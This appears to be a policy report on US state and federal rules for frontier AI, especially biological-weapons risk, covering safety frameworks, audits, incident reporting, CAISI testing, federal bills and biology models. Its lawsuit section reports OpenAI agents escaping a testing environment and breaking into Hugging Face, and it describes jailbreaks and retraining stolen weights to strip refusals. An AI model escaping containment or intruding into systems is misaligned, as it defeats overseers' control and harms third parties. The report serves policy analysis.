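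Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the law's most significant departure from the other two. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

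The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess the developer's internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. An auditor could correctly report that a company had followed its framework in every detail, even if the framework set the threshold for biological danger far too high.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Such standards could also be useful in Illinois, where the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". That phrase has a settled meaning in accounting but a much less settled one in AI safety, where researchers still disagree about how to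 measure uplift. MLex's summary mentions no duty on developers to commission an audit. California's SB 53 requires only that large developers explain how they use third parties and disclose how far those parties were involved.

### Penalties and a comparison

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and the engrossed Illinois bill set the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million by definition, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue, although a company could incur several.

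The main penalty clauses also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must by law report incidents, but these clauses set no penalty if it doesn't.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Harm covered | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
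| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Risk summary | On or before release | Same | Same, machine-readable |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual audit | No | No | Yes |
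| Company filing required to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What a framework promises about biological weapons

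OpenAI published a governance framework in May 2026 that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main safeguards for biology are refusal training, classifiers and security for the model weights.

In refusal training, the developer uses examples of dangerous requests while building the model to adjust its parameters until it usually declines them. This produces only a tendency to refuse, which innocent-sounding wording can weaken, as SecureBio found with GPT-5.5.

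A classifier is a separate program that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous. It can therefore stop a user who has already got the model to cooperate. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask similar questions, so a stricter classifier blocks more dangerous exchanges but also obstructs more legitimate work. Developers also invite outsiders to look for weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service describes an OpenAI competition that offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

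Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifier and retrain it to stop refusing. Developers therefore restrict which employees and systems can access the weights, and they watch for attempts to copy them.

The statutes require a framework to cover the security of unreleased weights, but they refer to "mitigations" without mentioning refusal training or classifiers. A framework that listed refusal training as the only mitigation for a model with dangerous biological capabilities would probably satisfy the wording.

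### Enforcing a text that the developer can rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). SB 53, which was already in force, does not prevent a developer from making such a change. It requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

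The duty to comply with a framework has some effect even though a developer can change its framework. Before SB 53, a company could ignore its own policy without breaking any law written for the purpose. Now a large developer violates the law if it promises a classifier for a certain class of model and then releases such a model without the classifier, unless it changed the promise first. If it changes the promise, it must publicly explain why, which lets customers, journalists and legislators respond. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and its safety staff can report a breach to the Attorney General.

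The law sets no minimum standard for the promises companies make in their frameworks, and it gives them a reason to promise less. A company can easily break a commitment to adopt a specific safeguard by a specific date, but it is almost impossible to break one to "consider appropriate measures". As written, the law would also let a company weaken a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the new framework weeks later. The model's transparency report would reveal some of this, because it must summarise what the company did to follow its framework.

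### When a model reaches a biological capability level

Suppose it is 2028 and all three laws are fully in force. A large developer is testing a new model and finds that it can significantly help a person with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon. This is roughly the level Anthropic calls CB-1. The company has not released the model.

Finding that a model has a dangerous capability does not by itself trigger the 15-day or 72-hour reporting deadline in any state, because the capability is not a critical safety incident. If employees are using the model inside the company, the developer must include any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use in its next regular summary to each state.

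The company must then take the steps it committed to in its framework for this level. These could be adding classifiers and tightening security for model weights on the promised schedule, or only holding a review by senior managers.

Before or when it releases the model in California, the company must publish its transparency report, with summaries of the biological assessment, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It does not need anyone's approval. If it decides not to release the model, it does not have to publish the finding, so other developers and the public might not learn that a model had reached this level.

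New York requires the same report and also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and doesn't cover the model's biological capabilities. A developer that operates without one can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's new office can adopt rules that require further reporting, so it could later ask to see more of the biological evidence.

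Illinois has a similar filing rule and also requires an annual audit. If the company released the model without the classifiers it had promised, the auditor should find this and describe it in the audit report. That could happen many months after the release, because the law does not require an audit of each model before release.

None of the three laws forbids the release on the ground that the model is dangerous. A company would comply with all three if it promised weak safeguards, applied them and described them accurately. If it promised strong safeguards and then left them out, it would be in violation and could face a penalty, but the laws do not expressly let the Attorney General stop the release. Promising stricter safeguards therefore exposes a company to more legal risk.

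### The case against OpenAI

The most prominent state action against a frontier developer so far concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

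The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. The company also said it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

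The state's two claims rest on public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which both apply to businesses in general. News reports of the case do not mention SB 53, but a violation of it could still form part of the case because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. The general laws help the state by letting a court order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53 expressly offers only a civil penalty for breaches of its rules on frameworks, reports and incidents. But the complaint seeks $2,500 for each proven violation, far below the $1 million maximum in SB 53.

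SB 53 also fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. No injuries have been reported, so the attack would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. A biological near miss would raise the same problem. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more relevant to the attack, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive. If the nuisance claim succeeds, the state may be able to act against careless testing of biological capabilities before anyone is hurt.

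Other states have used gentler pressure, with a coalition of 15 demanding transparency and accountability from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have reported a penalty under SB 53 itself. California may be preparing for more cases. Jenner & Block reported in 2025 that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

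### Too little substance, or too many states

Critics often say these laws produce paperwork without making models safer. An analysis from the California State Assembly acknowledges that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California must rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions to discover violations. This description is fair, and the problem is particularly worrying in biology, where a company has good reasons to redact the details an outsider would need.

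Defenders can reply that disclosure was far from complete before these laws. California's legislature found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison supports this, since it listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers. There is also no agreed test that a legislature could have written into law. Even the 2025 laboratory trial was inconclusive, and the models it tested are already out of date.

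That is a good reason not to put a particular test in a statute, but a weaker reason to impose no duty of care at all. A legislature could require reasonable safeguards before release and leave regulators or courts to decide what is reasonable, as they do for many other dangerous products. Even Anthropic, one of the regulated companies, has proposed more than the states require. In June 2026 it suggested that governments make frontier developers test for catastrophic risks, mitigate them and answer to a government agency, according to the Congressional Research Service.

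The opposite complaint is that companies will face different rules in different states. So far the differences are fairly small. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that New York's law closely follows California's in many respects, and the three states share their main definitions almost word for word. A company can handle the different incident deadlines by reporting everywhere within 72 hours. The audits are a larger difference, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reports that some industry groups objected to them. The burden would grow considerably if another state required a different audit or defined catastrophic risk differently.

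State leaders answer that they are filling a gap. Pritzker said at the Illinois signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reports. Newsom also called for national regulation when he signed California's auditor laws. The state statutes each let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated, though Illinois will designate only a rule that also requires independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but Congress has not yet passed a general AI law that could replace it.

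## Federal testing of frontier models and voluntary commitments

In 2024 the Department of Commerce required the developers of the largest AI models to report to it. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025, and the federal government has since relied on voluntary tests and on company promises that it cannot enforce. Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, some of which would also override the three state laws.

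### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Broadly, these are general-purpose models capable enough to threaten national security. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required each company to describe its training work, who held the model weights, and how it protected both. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

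NIST was supposed to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any testing they had done on whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This interim requirement also covered hacking and self-replication, but not chemical weapons.

Until Commerce set its own technical thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, probably because developers train biological AI models with far less computation than chatbots, so the general threshold alone would have missed nearly all of them. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would need more than 11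 days to reach the general threshold but only about 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

Biden's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. This let him act without a new vote in Congress, but he only required companies to report. Section 4.2 did not require a company to test for biological risks before NIST issued its guidance, and it did not let Commerce delay a release because of a bad result.

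Commerce first used a mandatory survey, and by September 2024 it had collected the first responses from major developers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. That month its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter any training runs or computing clusters above set sizes, or confirm that they had nothing new to report. The rule was still not final in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Trump revoked the underlying executive order two months later, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule.

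The order is no longer in effect, but all three state laws use its 10²⁶ threshold. Neither those laws nor the main federal bill includes an equivalent of the order's lower threshold for biological models.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, calls for CAISI to lead government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical and biological ones, in partnership with the models' developers. A separate passage on biosecurity mostly concerns synthetic DNA and calls for federally funded institutions to buy it only from suppliers that screen their customers. That passage also calls for CAISI to build and update national security evaluations with security agencies and research institutions.

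The AI Action Plan is a statement of policy and puts no duty on developers. It kept the idea that the government should know what frontier models can do, but let developers decide whether to cooperate. Trump issued three executive orders alongside it, which Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes as covering the language models that federal agencies buy, data centre construction, and AI exports.

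### How CAISI tests a model

Developers supply their models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. Neither round of announcements included Meta.

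CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing can take place before or after release. Developers often provide a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which is particularly useful in biology. Testing the ordinary product mainly shows how often it refuses, while testing a version that does not refuse shows what an attacker could get from the model after jailbreaking it or stealing its weights.

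Experts from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they give CAISI regular feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government specialists can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of how weapons programs succeed or fail. This is probably the best argument for having a federal office do the work, because neither a company alone nor a state attorney general can make that comparison.

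The agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In its announcement, NIST gives no further detail about the tests or the results that would cause alarm, and it does not promise to publish findings. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, did publish joint reports with its British counterpart in late 2024 on a version of Claude and on OpenAI's o1. Both reports covered biological capabilities. But most of what the public knows about a new model's biological risks still comes from the company that sells it.

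CAISI could publish which models it has tested for biological risks and whether each developer has fixed the problems CAISI found, while keeping the detailed results secret.

CAISI cannot require a company to sign an agreement, hand over a particular model, wait for the results or change its safeguards, and it cannot stop a release. NIST describes the outcome of CAISI's testing as "voluntary product improvements". A company that ignored a serious warning would put its reputation at considerable risk, but only if the warning became known.

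Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that companies can report the results of their safety evaluations to CAISI, but no federal law requires them to (Pannu 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). She welcomed CAISI's testing of language models but said that biological AI models and automated laboratory systems had not received similar testing. She asked Congress to give CAISI the authority and money to develop tests for biological models.

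### An early-access order that covers only hacking

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a second voluntary arrangement. Developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities".

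A model's abilities in biology and chemistry do not affect that decision, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would not qualify, however dangerous it was. This gap may not matter much for today's leading chatbots, which tend to be good at both, and CAISI can still test them for biological risks under its own agreements. It would matter more for a model built mainly for science.

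The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. In *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, Linklaters considers the final version friendlier to industry than earlier leaked drafts. The White House met Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August to go over the resulting framework, according to Goryachev's (2026) blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*.

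### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* does not list Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, as a signatory.

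The two-page accord sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

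The first layer covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It does not use the words "biological weapons" or "chemical weapons", and it does not define what level of capability should worry a company or what safeguard should follow. The accord is more specific about hacking. Companies must ensure that their models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine links this wording to a series of incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

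The outside auditor's task is to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", so weak controls could pass, as with the audits in Illinois. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are left to develop standards together in regular meetings.

The accord creates no legal duty or penalty, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that publicly claimed to follow it but did not might face a claim under general laws against deceiving customers. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For companies that already publish safety frameworks and hire outside testers, the main additions are probably the board committee and a more regular role for auditors.

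### Federal bills

According to the Congressional Research Service, S. 3952, a Senate bill, would have NIST establish standards and evaluation tools for AI, and it also addresses the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological and radiological threats. As the service describes it, the bill assigns the work to NIST to improve the government's testing and does not require developers to submit to tests.

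The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would have written CAISI into law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it incorporated the text of a bipartisan bill under which the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the office's director. CAISI currently exists by decision of the Commerce Department, so a future secretary could shrink or close it without asking Congress.

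Other bills would make testing compulsory. S. 5616, a Senate bill from the previous U.S. Congress, cited warnings from defence, diplomatic and intelligence officials that advanced AI could enable the development of biological and chemical weapons. It lapsed when that Congress ended. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has not become law. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they take part.

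The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which grew out of the June draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers according to their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

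| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report on or before release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo an annual compliance audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
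| Very large | Also has revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could no longer comply by promising very little. State law has no equivalent. Penalties would also be much higher than under state law, at up to $1 million per violation per day.

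The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as the states do. It uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, and names chemical and biological weapons. But it covers any "assistance that is not publicly available", while the states' definitions cover only "expert-level" assistance. It also counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident, so a developer would have to report the theft of a dangerous model even if no one had been hurt.

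The licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer keeps risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The principle is sensible but very hard to apply. A verifier would have to weigh faster drug development against a small and disputed chance of an engineered outbreak. Uplift trials so far give only a rough idea of that chance, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

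A verifier that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. None of the state laws expressly gives an official the power to issue such orders. Still, the bill would not require approval before release, and it may be hard to show that a model poses an "imminent" risk if it could help someone make a weapon but nobody is yet known to have misused it.

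The bill would also do little about biological AI models. It would cover only general-purpose models trained on broad data, and it would let the Under Secretary raise the computation threshold but not lower it.

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again, and they may no longer agree on the text. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models, but Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

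A law on frontier models would still need Republican votes. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, but they will hold 56 Senate seats, four fewer than are usually needed to end debate on a bill. Trump, who has resisted new AI safety rules, could also veto a bill that passed. Some interest is bipartisan. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has two Democratic chairs and one Republican chair.

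Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to governments has no legal status. It lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and AI systems that automate AI research. It does not list chemical weapons. Developers would test their models, reduce the risks, publish their findings, and answer to a government agency. A second part covers how society could prepare for biological and cyber threats from any model. Anthropic already does much of the testing it recommends, so the proposal would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that does not, which is a reason to examine the details closely but hardly a reason to reject the idea.

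### Who should regulate: the pre-emption dispute

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict or where Congress chooses to take over a subject. The technology industry has sought pre-emption for AI since at least 2025. A proposal to bar state AI laws for ten years failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

Trump then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

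An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. This is hard because Congress has passed no general AI law that a state law could conflict with. The Federal Trade Commission argues in a proposed policy statement that existing federal rules already displace laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its act before any court ruled on the suits against it, so the pre-emption theory remains untested.

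Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, covered frontier developers and was much like California's law. It had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

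The June draft in Congress would have frozen certain state AI laws for three years, and DLA Piper thought its wording could cover all three frontier statutes. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. The narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws do.

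The industry's case for pre-empting state AI laws rests mainly on cost and consistency. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting requirements fall hardest on small businesses and may drive some services out of certain states. His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, so it is weak evidence against the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on a few very large companies.

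Opponents reply that a freeze would stop states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a December debate with Schruers (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But Fiefia also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Biological weapons are about the clearest example, because an outbreak would not stop at a state border and most of the people who can judge the threat work for federal agencies.

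For weapons risk, the main question is what would replace the state laws. A court victory for the task force could remove them without replacing them. The original FRONTIER Act would replace them with rules that are stricter on several points, including stolen weights, minimum standards and emergency orders. The bill's summary mentions no whistleblower protection, but states could perhaps keep theirs because whistleblower protection is not among the subjects the bill takes over.

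In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Alan Butler, the privacy center's director, favours something similar and wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. A floor would let states respond if federal standards were too weak, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. Illinois requires an annual audit of any developer with revenue above $500 million, while the FRONTIER Act would reserve its more thorough review of safeguards for companies with revenue above $5 billion. It is not obvious which would catch more dangerous models.

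## Specialised biology models and models anyone can download

The California, New York and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act would probably require nothing of a university laboratory that trained an AI model to design viruses and put it online for anyone to download. Legislators wrote these rules with chatbots in mind, but biological AI models are usually much smaller and often come from universities. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that biological models may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy response.

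### Why the legal thresholds miss them

Most duties in the state laws apply only if a model is general-purpose, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and belongs to a developer with annual revenue above $500 million. A typical biological AI model meets none of these conditions.

ESM3, which generates proteins, is one of the largest specialised biology models. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reported using about 10²⁴ operations to train the biggest version. That is a hundredth of the state threshold but ten times the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of models released since September 2024, gives a range of 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations for the small share of models with estimates. A single modern AI chip could finish a training run at the bottom of that range within minutes.

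Lowering the threshold would solve only part of the problem. According to Epoch AI, biological AI seems to be limited mainly by the supply of good data, and computation may matter even less for the capabilities that worry biosecurity experts. A small model trained on hazardous data could therefore be more dangerous than a large one trained on harmless data. A threshold of 10²³ operations would cover only a few of the largest models. Lowering it enough to cover every risky model would also bring in many student projects.

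The revenue test also excludes most developers, because universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models. Companies, some of them very large, produce a greater share of the best-known models. But a company such as Google probably has no obligations under these laws for a specialised model like AlphaFold 3, because the model is not general-purpose.

The state laws may still reach biological models indirectly, through the chatbots that operate them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that a general-purpose system can help a person choose a suitable biological tool, explain how to use it and translate its inputs and outputs. Recent evaluations suggest that AI agents can already do some of this themselves. A frontier developer could reasonably include such combinations in its assessment of catastrophic risk, but the laws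 do not require it to, and the developer of the biological tool still has no duty under them.

Federal policy leaves much the same gap. The Congressional Research Service points out that the November 2026 DNA screening policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of design software. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research mostly does not cover purely computational work.

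### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI started its survey with about 34,000 candidate papers. It used language models to pick out those that introduced a relevant AI model and to extract details such as the training data and any safeguards. This produced a list of 1,196 models, including frontier language models. Researchers reviewed 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

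Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, such as output filters, access restrictions or the removal of dangerous sequences from the training data. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models. Safeguards were documented for 95% of frontier language models, compared with 1.4% of all other models, or roughly 17. Only 2.3% of all models came with a report of tests for dangerous capabilities. An earlier, smaller count by Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, also found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models, although the most capable ones tended to have more.

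Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked, so even the 1.4% figure may overstate how many models are protected. But many of the models probably need no safeguards, because they would not help an attacker. Knowing how many of the potentially dangerous models lack safeguards would be more useful, but a count of all biological models does not show this.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the models that deserve attention. They found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools in eight categories and narrowed them down to 57 at the frontier. They then gave each tool a single score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up.

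The 13 Red tools make up 23% of the 57, but this share can't be applied to all biological tools because the researchers selected the most advanced ones. The index is meant to set priorities for closer assessment, so a Red rating is weaker evidence than a test showing what a person could do with the tool. More worryingly, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that over 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, are open source.

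The 57 tools came from 24 countries, so an American law on developers would not cover many of them. Most had appeared within the 18 months before the research, so any official list of risky models would quickly go out of date. RAND is now building an observatory that will track new tools continuously and give developers a calculator for assessing their own tools.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

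A developer can try to limit what a model learns by removing sensitive data before training. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the version of ESM3 that anyone can download was also trained without certain viral data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models did worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses. Removing the data therefore has some effect, but it also makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses to develop vaccines.

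Further training can reverse the effect of excluding data. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had excluded. The model became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen, and at a prediction task relevant to biosecurity. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that a separate group of researchers found that excluded knowledge either returned with little effort or had never fully disappeared.

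These experiments measured predictions on a computer, and a model that predicts viral sequences well may still be unable to design a working virus. They do show that filtering gives weak protection once anyone can download a model and retrain it. Filtering should work better for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where users cannot retrain it without the developer's permission. Undoing a filter also requires suitable data, which is a good reason to protect some of that data too.

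### Restricting the most dangerous data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data. The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below; this is the vast majority of biological data and would have no restrictions |
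| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and severity in viruses likely to infect people |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms |

Controls would become stricter with each level. Possible measures include hardware keys, records of who opened which data, and limits on how much a user can download. For the highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they can run their own programs on the data without copying it out. Staff would check results before releasing them from the system, and scientists could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

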